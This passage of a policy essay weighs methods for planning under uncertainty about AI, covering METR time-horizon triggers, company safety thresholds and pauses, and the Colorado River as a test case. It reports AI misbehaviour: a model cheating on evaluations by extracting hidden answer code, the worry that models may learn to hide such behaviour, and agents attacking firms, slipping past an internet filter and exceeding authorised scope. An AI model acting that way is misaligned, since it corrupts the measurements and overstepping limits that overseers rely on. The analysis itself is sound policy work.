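Winter and Bullock tested their strategy in prose. They say that most of their measures will turn out to be redundant if progress levels off. If the government launches a crash programme, it will do better with informed staff already in place, and if it wants to avoid one, it will need other good options. This is a small stress test, but it leaves out the case in which AI arrives before the government has built the capacity, even though they assume that building it would take years.

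Winter and Bullock justify the cost by expected value. Even with a 95% chance that the money achieves nothing, they write, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify a measure a thousand times over. Taken literally, this requires a benefit 20,000 times the cost, since 0.05 × 20,000 = 1,000. It also assumes that the measure can't backfire. If it also had a 5% chance of doing equally large harm, the expected benefit would be zero even before subtracting the cost. They do warn against counterproductive measures, so their argument depends on judging each measure's risks, however large its possible benefit.

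AGI Rideout depends more on one disputed assumption. A resilient country can absorb many kinds of attack, and participants in the cyberattack exercises also prioritised better resilience. But someone who believes that the first country to build AGI could soon overcome any defence would consider resilience inadequate. Participants in the exercise about China's AGI programme disagreed on this same point.

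*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) comes closer to naming a measure for resilience. It uses four scenarios with different costs from AI risk to explore the net benefits to a country and to the world. Even without precise figures, critics can use a measure like this to ask whether resilience is worth its cost.

### An illustrative pathways map for outside testing

None of these strategies includes a map of which action should follow which. The short example below shows what one might look like for the outside testing of the most capable AI systems. All of its numbers are invented.

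The objective is for independent testers to examine every leading developer's best system before release and find at least 80% of the faults planted in it as a check.

| Action | It works until | Next action | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies invite outside testers voluntarily | A leading company refuses, or releases a system before the tests end | Required private testing or government testing | Already in place |
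| The law requires tests by licensed private testers | The testers find fewer than 80% of the planted faults | Government testing | 2 years |
| A government institute tests systems, with full access and the power to delay a release | Systems become dangerous while developers are still using them internally | Inspection during development | 3 years |
| Inspectors also examine systems during training and internal use | Developers move the work beyond the inspectors' reach | An international agreement | 4 years |

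If AI progresses slowly, voluntary testing might be enough for a decade. If it progresses quickly, a government might have to skip private testing and go directly to its own institute.

All four routes stop working if someone releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, from a country where the tests don't apply. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) put officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France in a similar position in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the first half, criminals misuse a model from a company that the government has backed, so the government has some influence over the company. In the second, a competitor's open-weight model with few safeguards removes that influence. The map therefore needs a separate route for protecting hospitals, power grids and other likely targets, and work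 on it has to start before testing fails.

The share of planted faults that testers find can serve as a signpost. Because this indicator falls towards its limit instead of rising, the formula is:

trigger = tipping point + (yearly fall × lead time)

Suppose the share drops by 5 percentage points a year. A government institute takes three years to set up, so work on it should begin when the share reaches 80 + 5 × 3 = 95%. If the share drops by 10 points a year, the trigger is 110%. The share can't exceed 100%, so the government would have to start while the testers were still finding every planted fault.

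In that case, the government needs to do some of the work in advance, and many of Winter and Bullock's recommendations would help it do so. It could hire testers, set up secure ways to receive companies' data, and let a regulator update the definition of the systems that the law covers. Winter and Bullock illustrate the last point with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A testing law with that definition could have failed to meet its objective almost immediately.

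Sarma and colleagues would be wary of the map's fixed limits. They propose signs that should make planners reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own, but they advise against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. People dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. But in the European exercises, officials without agreed thresholds spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. A reasonable compromise is to have a threshold start preparations or force a decision by a set date, but leave the choice of action open.

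### When "robust" only means agreeable

Technical expertise, testing and better monitoring appear in most of these recommendations. They may help in most futures, or they may just be measures that hardly anyone minds. Winter and Bullock observe that nobody seems to oppose more investment in testing, at least publicly. It is also hard to imagine a future in which "more expertise" fails, because the phrase doesn't specify what the experts will do. Sarma and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that people can defend almost any amount of spending on safety if preparing too little could be catastrophic, so this argument doesn't help a government choose how much to spend.

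One reply is that popular measures often aren't adopted. According to Winter and Bullock, legislators have treated a proposed federal testing law as a bill that sends a message but has no serious chance of passing. They also estimate that an abandoned reporting rule would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. If a measure this easy isn't adopted, drawing attention to it is useful, even if it was never controversial.

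A better reply is that a robust strategy can reject options. Winter and Bullock oppose licences that require developers to prove a system safe first, a treaty that bans advanced AI, and the ten-year ban on state AI laws that the Senate voted down 99 to 1 in 2025. They also leave out wider emergency powers, which could be vital if AI escaped human control but which a government could abuse to punish its critics. They dropped these powers without using a quantitative model, by considering two futures and finding that a measure that helps in one could do serious harm in the other.

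Anyone who calls a measure robust could do the same in public, by saying what counts as success, what else the money could buy, and in which credible future the measure does worse than the alternative. A government testing institute would be largely redundant if AI progress stopped. If it takes three years to build, it would also be too late for dangerous AI in 2027 or 2028. The claim then narrows from "the institute is robust" to "the institute is useful if dangerous AI arrives from about 2030 onwards", which is much easier to debate.

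### Combinations that nobody wrote down

The other objection is that a few scenarios cover only a small share of the possible futures. Four scenarios would be less than 1% of Hua and Belfield's 486 futures. The omitted futures matter most when conditions cause harm mainly in combination, as in the Inland Empire.

Planners can argue that many combinations of assumptions make no sense or lead to the same advice. If a discussion shows that only two assumptions change what people would do, nine futures may be enough to cover every combination of three values for each. But this works only if the group recognises the important assumptions, and the handwritten scenarios for the Inland Empire missed them.

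Planners can also choose the futures so that every pair of values from two of Hua and Belfield's variables occurs together in at least one future. One variable has six values and the others have three each, so covering the 18 pairs between the six-valued variable and any other takes at least 18 futures. A careful choice of 18 is enough to cover every pair, and a workshop could get through that many in a few days. However, any three of the three-valued variables have 27 possible combinations, so 18 futures must miss at least a third of them, and a plan that fails only when three particular things go wrong could easily pass.

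## Would warning signs of AI progress come early enough to change plans?

Planners who can't list every dangerous combination of conditions can still plan to watch for trouble and respond to it. This works only if the warning leaves enough time to act. Sea level rises by a few millimetres a year, so planners have decades of warning, but some measures of AI capability double several times in the time it takes to pass a law.

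### The trigger for a measure that doubles

Suppose an indicator doubles at a steady pace. During an action's lead time it will double (lead time ÷ doubling time) times. If the action has to be working when the indicator reaches its limit, people must start when the indicator reaches:

trigger = limit ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

A natural indicator for AI is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI system completes about half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for it. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, gives a current doubling time of roughly four months. The table shows the trigger as a share of the limit.

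| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 49% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 24% |
| 18 months | 17% (about 1/6) | 4% (about 1/23) | 1.4% (about 1/71) |
| 3 years | 3% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

For the town that needed 15 years to build a new dike, the trigger was 85% of the limit if the sea rose slowly and 70% if it rose fast. For an AI measure that takes 18 months to put in place, the highest trigger is about twelve times the lowest, depending on how fast AI progresses. People would also have to act while the indicator was still far below the level that worried them, when it is hardest to persuade a legislature.

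Suppose a government wants inspectors inside AI companies by the time AI can do a month of expert work, or about 160 hours, and needs 18 months to get them there. When it must start depends on how fast AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, is doubling. The government must start when the horizon reaches 27 hours if the doubling time is seven months, 7 hours if it is four months, and a little over 2 hours if it is 89 days. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 2 hours in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 7 hours in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Nobody can say reliably when a model passes 27 hours, because METR does not trust its measurements at that length. If the government has not started by December 2026, it is well over a year late under the 89-day doubling time, about ten months late under the four-month one, and unable to tell under the seven-month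 one.

The indicator also rises in jumps as new models are released. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, so a government that watched only Anthropic's models would have seen the indicator go from 5 hours to 12, skipping 7. At a four-month doubling time, that overshoot alone shortens the warning by three months.

### How much an error in the indicator matters

In March, METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, described a statistical mistake that it had just fixed. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. This sounds serious, but an indicator that doubles every four months makes up 20% in less than six weeks. The time lost or gained through a wrong reading is:

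error in time = doubling time × log₂(error factor)

The 89-day figure predates the fix, so the true doubling time since 2024 is probably slightly longer.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at a four-month doubling time. A cautious planner could allow for this by lowering the trigger, though five months is a lot to lose from an 18-month lead time.

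A change in the doubling time would do more damage. If it fell from four months to two as the government began its 18-month programme, the government should have set the trigger at 1/512 of the limit instead of 1/23. In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed, which makes such a change harder to dismiss, although that finding uses a different index.

There is also some evidence that multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is not always equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models passed through the easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may have made the trend since 2024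 look faster than it will be from here. The trigger rule depends on a steady doubling time, but planners have reasons to suspect that progress could speed up or slow down.

### Whether anyone can read the indicator

METR gives each AI system about 230 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records whether it passes or fails. It then fits a curve:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ h)^β)

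Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. To estimate h, METR needs many tasks that the system often fails, and it is running out of them. In January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those and estimated the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

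A handful of tasks can therefore change the result. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop is mainly measurement noise. In the example above, including or excluding them would determine whether the government was three months past its trigger or had only just reached it.

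The worst case so far is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) evaluated in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. For example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
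| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 18 months if the indicator doubles every four months. A government whose programme took 18 months could not have told from this evaluation whether it still had that much time or had already run out.

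METR resorted to judgement, using other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but an automatic trigger can't rely on judgement. OpenAI's legal and communications teams also had to approve the post, though METR reports that their review changed none of its conclusions.

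Cheating raises another problem with using bad behaviour as a signpost. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A falling count of incidents could therefore mean either that AI is safer or that it is more dangerous.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but were weaker on those requiring judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its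 staff considered none of the designs useful.

So a planner also has to choose which ability to watch. If AI research needs good judgement about what to investigate, a trigger based on the coding trend may go off years before anyone automates the research. Naam's data on real work make this more plausible. But if routine engineering is most of the job, as Anthropic argues, a planner who waits for AI to show better judgement would start too late.

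### What companies know before the public does

Outsiders usually measure models after their release, while companies use better ones internally. METR's November report on Anthropic drew on three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that someone who saw only the public models could have argued that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The internal models made that argument untenable. If the public learns of a model's abilities four months after training ends, that delay is long enough for a full doubling at the current rate.

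The same report shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic has said it will have specific protections in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. These include making its AI harder to steal and monitoring all of its AI development. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in August that its models had not reached that point. METR's best estimate for October was that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, which puts the threshold near the middle of the range. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed it.

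Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists reasons METR gave for doubting its own estimate. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress further.

Anthropic's threshold marks the point by which protections must already be in place. In adaptive pathways terms, this is a tipping point, and the company also needs an earlier trigger for starting work on the protections. If they take a year to prepare and work starts only after a test shows that the threshold has been crossed, they will be at least a year late.

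### From "High" to "Critical" in seven months

OpenAI has two danger levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical, and each requires stronger safeguards. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first launch it treated as High, as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. If a government had taken the February launch as its trigger to start protecting hospitals and power grids, it would have had seven months before the Critical designation. An 18-month programme would finish in August 2027, almost a year after that designation.

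The seven-month gap is a single case, from one company and one kind of danger. It reflects OpenAI's judgements as well as its models. If the company had been less cautious in February, the gap would have been shorter, but nobody would have been safer.

Companies responded in 2026, partly by pausing. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and reports by Reuters, Axios, Anadolu Agency and the Press Trust of India.

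| Response | What came before it |
|---|---|
| 7 August: OpenAI pauses internal work on Astra that does not meet stronger controls | It cannot rule out that Astra will reach Critical |
| 18 August: OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and keeps its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July |
| 31 August: Anthropic reports that it halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests |
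| Early September: OpenAI begins releasing Astra, but limits its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers | OpenAI names Astra a Critical model |
| Late September: OpenAI pauses other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September |
| Late September: OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

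The Associated Press instead reports that OpenAI paused in late September because its agents had probed American government sites during the summer. On either account, the company acted after something had gone wrong, much as the government in the Waas pathways moved to the next measure only after a flood. The August pause over Astra is the clearest exception, because OpenAI acted on a forecast of what the model might be able to do.

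The pauses also show that some responses need little warning, since a company can stop its own training within days. But a two-week pause slows one developer while the others continue, and it only helps if somebody can do something worthwhile in that time. Hospitals with vulnerable software, for example, gain very little unless somebody is ready to repair it.

### Triggers that a company can withdraw

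A trigger reassures people outside a company only if they expect the company to act on it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

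Anthropic has a serious argument for this. If it stops alone, a less careful company may take the lead. The same danger made weak inspections harmful in the small model of a testing law. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. It added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides whether those conditions have been met.

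OpenAI's September pause met little of that standard. An incident triggered it, and OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left OpenAI to judge when the pause should end. A condition about competitors creates a different problem, because it weakens the pledge most when the race is closest, which is probably when a pause would be most valuable. Neither problem proves that the companies will ignore their thresholds, but a government that relies on those thresholds should plan what it will do if they change.

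Governments are not much more specific. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, examined four sets of AI rules and guidance from the United States, China and the European Union. All four could be changed, but none specified what information should prompt a change. For example, it is unclear what evidence would lead the EU to add a kind of AI to its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't consider this necessarily a defect, since rules that try to foresee every case tend to fail. But it leaves officials to debate what the evidence means while their lead time runs out.

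Kolt and colleagues also argue that the case for strong intervention can weaken as information improves. Closing borders, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. By the time they know enough to be sure, closing borders may achieve nothing. This supports setting triggers early, though it also means more false alarms.

### Agreeing on responses beforehand

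Some of an action's lead time is unavoidable, such as the months needed to build equipment. The rest is spent deciding who should do what. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI companies have put nearly all their effort into preventing disasters and very little into agreeing on what everyone would do if prevention failed. Each trigger in their policies applies within one company and to one type of danger. Nobody has a clear trigger for an AI system that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biology laboratories.

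Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which would work roughly like this:

1. An independent panel writes a set of crisis scenarios.
2. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan that states what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. A public authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, duplication and actions that depend on somebody else's.
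4. The participants practise, and the panel revises the scenarios after exercises and real incidents.

In an exercise, a cloud provider might discover that a company's plan relies on the provider to shut down thousands of servers within an hour, and that it has no procedure for doing so. This would be much less harmful to discover in an exercise than during an attack. Companies could also put up bonds that they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

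The case for sharing plans rests partly on experiments about climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe was, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha thinks AI companies face similar uncertainty about where the danger begins and what the others will do. A registry can reduce the uncertainty about how others will respond, though not about where the threshold is.

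Nobody has tried this for AI, and Mengesha acknowledges several ways it could fail. Companies may file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, or participants may mistake filing a plan for being prepared. The panel may choose the wrong scenarios, perhaps under pressure from the companies. Triggers that go off too often would lose credibility. Bonds would help with broken promises, but only if someone could establish that a trigger had occurred, and the dispute over Anthropic's own line suggests that this could take months. Exercises seem more useful than the filings, since they would expose plans that companies aren't prepared to carry out.

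### Preparing for one early future or for several

Short warning seems to favour planning for a single future. If a slow action has to start at 1/23 of the limit, people will usually have to begin before the evidence shows which future they are in. They therefore have to pick one, and Karnofsky's leverage argument is a reason to pick one in which advanced AI arrives early.

But warning could be just as short if AI arrives late. Progress might stall until 2033 and then resume with the same doubling time. An action that takes 18 months would again have to start while AI was at a small fraction of the limit. Short warning is therefore a reason to prepare before the signs appear, whatever arrival date one expects.

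Someone planning for 2027 has time only for quick measures, as the example of verification technology showed. But people who wait until a later date becomes obvious will also start slow measures too late.

The alternative is to prepare cheaply for several futures to shorten lead times. Advance work of the kind Winter and Bullock recommend might let a government cut an 18-month action to six months. With a four-month doubling time, it could then raise its trigger from 1/23 of the limit to about 1/3 and wait for much better evidence before doing anything expensive.

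An example with invented numbers shows when preparing for one danger is better than preparing for several. Suppose a budget can pay either for full preparation against one danger, which would prevent 90% of the harm from it, or for cheap preparation against five equally harmful dangers, which would prevent 40% of the harm from whichever one occurs. Full preparation is better only if the chosen danger accounts for more than about 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9) of the five dangers' combined probability. If the warning is so short that cheap preparation prevents only 10% of the harm, that threshold drops to about 11%, and preparing for only one danger is much easier to justify.

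This disagreement is therefore partly about how much a half-prepared government could do in a few months. Unannounced exercises could test that by giving officials a deadline to get inspectors into a company or a software fix into every hospital. Hiring testers and drafting laws in advance could probably save a lot of time. But if engineers need one to two years to develop equipment for checking a treaty with China, advance paperwork won't cut that to six months. A government that wants the equipment has to decide without a clear warning, using whatever probabilities it finds credible.

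## Do these methods lead to better decisions?

A government choosing how to plan for AI would want to know whether any of these methods has improved decisions elsewhere. Lempert describes the aim of robust decision making (RDM) as better decisions, not better predictions. That aim is harder to check. Anyone can compare a forecast with what happened, but nobody can observe what a water agency would have done if it had planned differently. The available studies each answer part of the question:

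| Kind of study | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Whether a planning aid changes what people choose | Whether they would choose the same way in a real job, and how it would turn out |
| Review of published cases | Who uses a method, and how | Whether they would have decided differently without it |
| History of one case | Whether the decision resembles the advice | Whether the advice caused it |
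| Grading of a scenario | Whether events match it | Whether the plans people made with it were any good |

### An experiment with an imaginary fishery

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to recommend a fishery management strategy that met several objectives. The fishery's future was highly uncertain. Participants used a computer tool that encouraged them to look through a large and varied set of options. One version presented scenarios and the other presented forecasts. Columbia University's outline of the project, also titled *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, describes the forecasts as best-estimate probabilities. The experiment therefore compared something like the water planners' approach with something like Ord's.

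Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to pick robust strategies. Gong and colleagues think this was largely because these participants paid more attention to the worst cases.

This is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty affects what people choose, because the researchers had a comparison group. It is weaker evidence that the choices were better. Suppose a cautious catch limit earns a fishing town 60 if the fish stock is healthy and 50 if it is fragile, while a generous limit earns 100 if the stock is healthy and nothing if it is fragile. The cautious limit is more robust, but it has the higher expected value only if the chance of a fragile stock is above 44%. If the chance is 10%, the cautious limit earns 59 on average and the generous one 90. Residents who chose the cautious limit because the worst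 case frightened them would then give up an average of 31 for safety. That may still be the right choice if one bad year would ruin the town.

The researchers originally planned to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, which the outline calls the "right" decision. They could do this because they had invented the fishery and knew which strategy worked. Nobody has a known right answer to check against when the decision is about a real dike or an AI law.

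According to a second outline from Columbia University, the idea behind the project was that scenarios may help people restructure a decision by designing additional and adaptive options. The result offers only limited support for this, since scenarios affected the final choice more than the search for options.

Scenarios can also make decisions worse. *Why providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* describes a study in which people forecast demand for products and decided how much to produce. Those given best-case and worst-case scenarios made worse production decisions and were no less overconfident. People seemed to discount whichever scenario conflicted with the latest demand figures, which made them more likely to see a trend in random movements.

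The two results are compatible because the tasks differed. Extreme cases may distract a forecaster who has to name one expected figure, but someone choosing a strategy for a fishery needs to know about them. The second result is still a warning for AI strategists, who might similarly dismiss the early arrival of advanced AI after a few disappointing product releases.

Two experiments are not much evidence. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* calls the evidence about effects on executives' judgment "almost nonexistent" and notes that the few earlier experiments conflict. The developers of RDM have also done some of the testing. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) evaluated scenario discovery through experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Lempert co-authored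 both that study and the fishery experiment. The results may still be right, but it would be reassuring if a sceptic repeated them.

### Most published cases are demonstrations

*Decision making under deep uncertainties* (Bonjean Stanton and Roelich, 2021) reviewed 37 applications of DMDU methods to infrastructure, mostly water, selected from more than 2,000 search results covering 2010 to early 2020. About 80% were demonstrations or research projects. The other seven or so had been carried out, or developed for a particular decision-maker.

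The reviewers did not check whether the demonstrations influenced later decisions, so some may have had effects that the review missed. They also left out documents in Dutch, although the methods are especially common in the Netherlands. The low share of real applications therefore does not prove that the methods fail, but it makes a long list of published cases much weaker evidence than it looks.

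In these cases, analysts mostly apply the methods on behalf of decision-makers, because the methods demand more time and thought than most officials can spare. In about a third of the documents, the people affected helped to define the problem or shape the scenarios. In the rest, they mainly supplied information or were just mentioned as people who should be involved. RDM's supporters expect it to build agreement, but that is hard to do among people who didn't take part.

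None of the 37 cases accounted for how an organisation's goals and culture limit its options. An analyst could easily recommend a plan that works in every simulated future but that the agency's finance department would reject.

Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues agree in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* that practical use of these methods "remains limited". Through a survey and consultation with experts, they identified 16 tools and 28 guides and other resources, and they attribute the limited use partly to how scattered these are. But they didn't measure whether agencies that had tried the tools were satisfied with them. If many agencies used robust decision making once and then went back to forecasts, a better catalogue of software wouldn't help much.

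Older kinds of scenario planning have a similar problem. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* warns that even well-made scenarios can fail to influence policy, for instance because the information is irrelevant or the scenarios lack support from key people. It also notes that there is too little research on the subject.

Much of the favourable evidence comes from the people who carried out the projects. Lempert and colleagues write that the Inland Empire study helped the agency build consensus even among people who doubted climate change, and that many other water agencies have since begun to use RDM. Their account deserves some weight because they were there, but consultants have little reason to publicise a project that made no difference, and a satisfied client might have reached the same decision without them.

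### The Colorado River

The Colorado River is a harder test than one water agency, because seven American states share it and about 40 million people depend on it. Its problems stem partly from a forecast. The Colorado River Compact of 1922 gave the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada) the right to 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year each. An acre-foot typically supplies about three households for a year.

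The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, says in its release *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* that these shares were based on an estimated average inflow of about 18 million acre-feet for 1906–1921. Those years were unusually wet, and the estimate appeared to leave 3 million acre-feet to spare.

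In December 2012, Reclamation and the seven states completed a study of the river's supply and demand up to 2060. Their middle estimate was that demand would by then exceed supply by about 3.2 million acre-feet a year. RAND analysts used RDM to find the conditions in which the system would fail. They concluded that Lake Mead, the reservoir that supplies the Lower Basin, was likely to drop too low if two things happened together:

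- the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year;
- its driest eight-year period averaged below 13 million.

Both conditions have since been evident, with natural flow averaging only a little over 12 million acre-feet a year since 2000. This shows limited foresight, because the drought was already twelve years old in 2012. The diagnosis was still useful, because the states learned from it that their system could fail even if conditions got no worse than in the recent past.

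The shortages followed, and the federal government declared the first official one in the Lower Basin in 2021. In the summer of 2026, KANW's *Feds to impose new cuts on lower Colorado River states* reported that Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the other main reservoir, together held less water than at any time since May 1957, before Lake Powell had begun to fill. By October, Lake Mead was at 27% capacity and Lake Powell at 22%, according to Duhownik's *Arizona joins lawsuit challenging Colorado River cuts*.

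The main rules for operating the reservoirs date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation formally began work on replacements in June 2023 and used DMDU methods again. Its analysts tested proposed rules against many possible sequences of river flow, and a public web tool let other people design and test their own. Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* records that the process produced six alternatives but no consensus. The states missed a federal deadline in February 2026.

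On 21 August, Reclamation's parent department, the U.S. Department of the Interior, adopted its own plan, which combines a ten-year framework with guidelines for the first two years (*Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations*, 2026). The table draws on Reclamation's release, National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026) and KSL's *Feds establish goal for Lake Powell elevations with finalized 2-year plan*.

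| | Framework to 2036 | Guidelines for 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower Basin cuts | Up to 3 million acre-feet a year | 1.25 million a year: 27% of Arizona's share, 17% of Nevada's and 10% of California's |
| Upper Basin cuts | Voluntary, up to 200,000 acre-feet | None mandatory |
| Releases from Lake Powell | 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year | Low enough to keep the lake at 3,510 feet above sea level; officials set the exact amounts in April 2027 |
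| Revision | New guidelines about every two years | |

Nevada sued three days later. Among other things, Nevada argues that the department failed to consider a reasonable range of alternatives, so even the breadth of the analysis is now in dispute. In October, Klepp (2026) reported in *Arizona joins lawsuit over Colorado River water cuts* that Arizona's water department was joining the case and that the state's reductions were due to start on 1 January 2027. The operator of the canal that supplies Phoenix and Tucson followed, according to KJZZ's *Arizona water agencies are in court over the Colorado River* (2026). On 6 November, Klepp (2026) reported in *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* that the government had asked for more time to respond.

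### Whether the analysis changed what officials decided

The federal plan resembles what a DMDU analyst might recommend. It sets ranges instead of fixed amounts, and officials revise the guidelines as conditions change. The 3,510-foot level is similar to a trigger set ahead of a tipping point, since it is about 20 feet above the point at which Glen Canyon Dam, which holds back Lake Powell, can no longer generate power. But the lake was only about 9 feet above 3,510 feet when the department adopted that level, which left very little lead time.

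The resemblance doesn't show that the analysis shaped the plan. National Law Review lists drought, low reservoirs, concerns about the dam and the states' failure to agree as the reasons for the decision. An official who had never heard of DMDU might also choose wide ranges and short guidelines, if only to leave room for the states to settle later. This flexibility also makes things harder for anyone who needs to plan around it. Utah's governor told reporters he would prefer a longer-range plan to one in two-year segments.

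The analysis also failed to produce an agreement among the states. Lempert hopes that people who disagree about the future can still agree on a plan. On the Colorado, almost the reverse happened. Both basins accept that there is less water than before, as KSL reports, but they disagree about who should use less. The Lower Basin offered voluntary cuts and wanted the Upper Basin to share the burden. The Upper Basin replied that it already goes short when less snow melts. Simulating more futures can't settle this dispute, because any cut that one basin avoids tends to fall on the other.

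Defenders of the methods could reply that the talks would have gone even worse without a shared analysis, or that the federal plan would have been cruder. They may be right, but to test this, researchers would need to compare the river with a similar one whose managers faced the same drought without using DMDU.

Comparing the river's history before and after the RDM analysis doesn't help much. The states agreed on shortage rules in 2007, before the analysis, and on further measures in 2019, after it, but failed to agree in 2026. By then there was much less water to divide, which could easily outweigh any benefit from better analysis. The RDM work seems to have identified the danger correctly, but it is hard to point to a decision that would have been different without it.

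### How *AI 2027* has fared

The most direct evidence so far on planning for one AI future is about whether that future is coming true. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compares the scenario's first year with actual events. For each numerical prediction, the group estimated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace, so 50% means half as fast. The overall figure was about 65%, which the group raised to about 75% in July. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

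| Subject | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among the top American companies |

The result depends partly on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions, instead of first grouping them by category, would have raised the February figure to 75%. The group rejected this method because 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the average. That choice is reasonable, and it made the scenario look less accurate.

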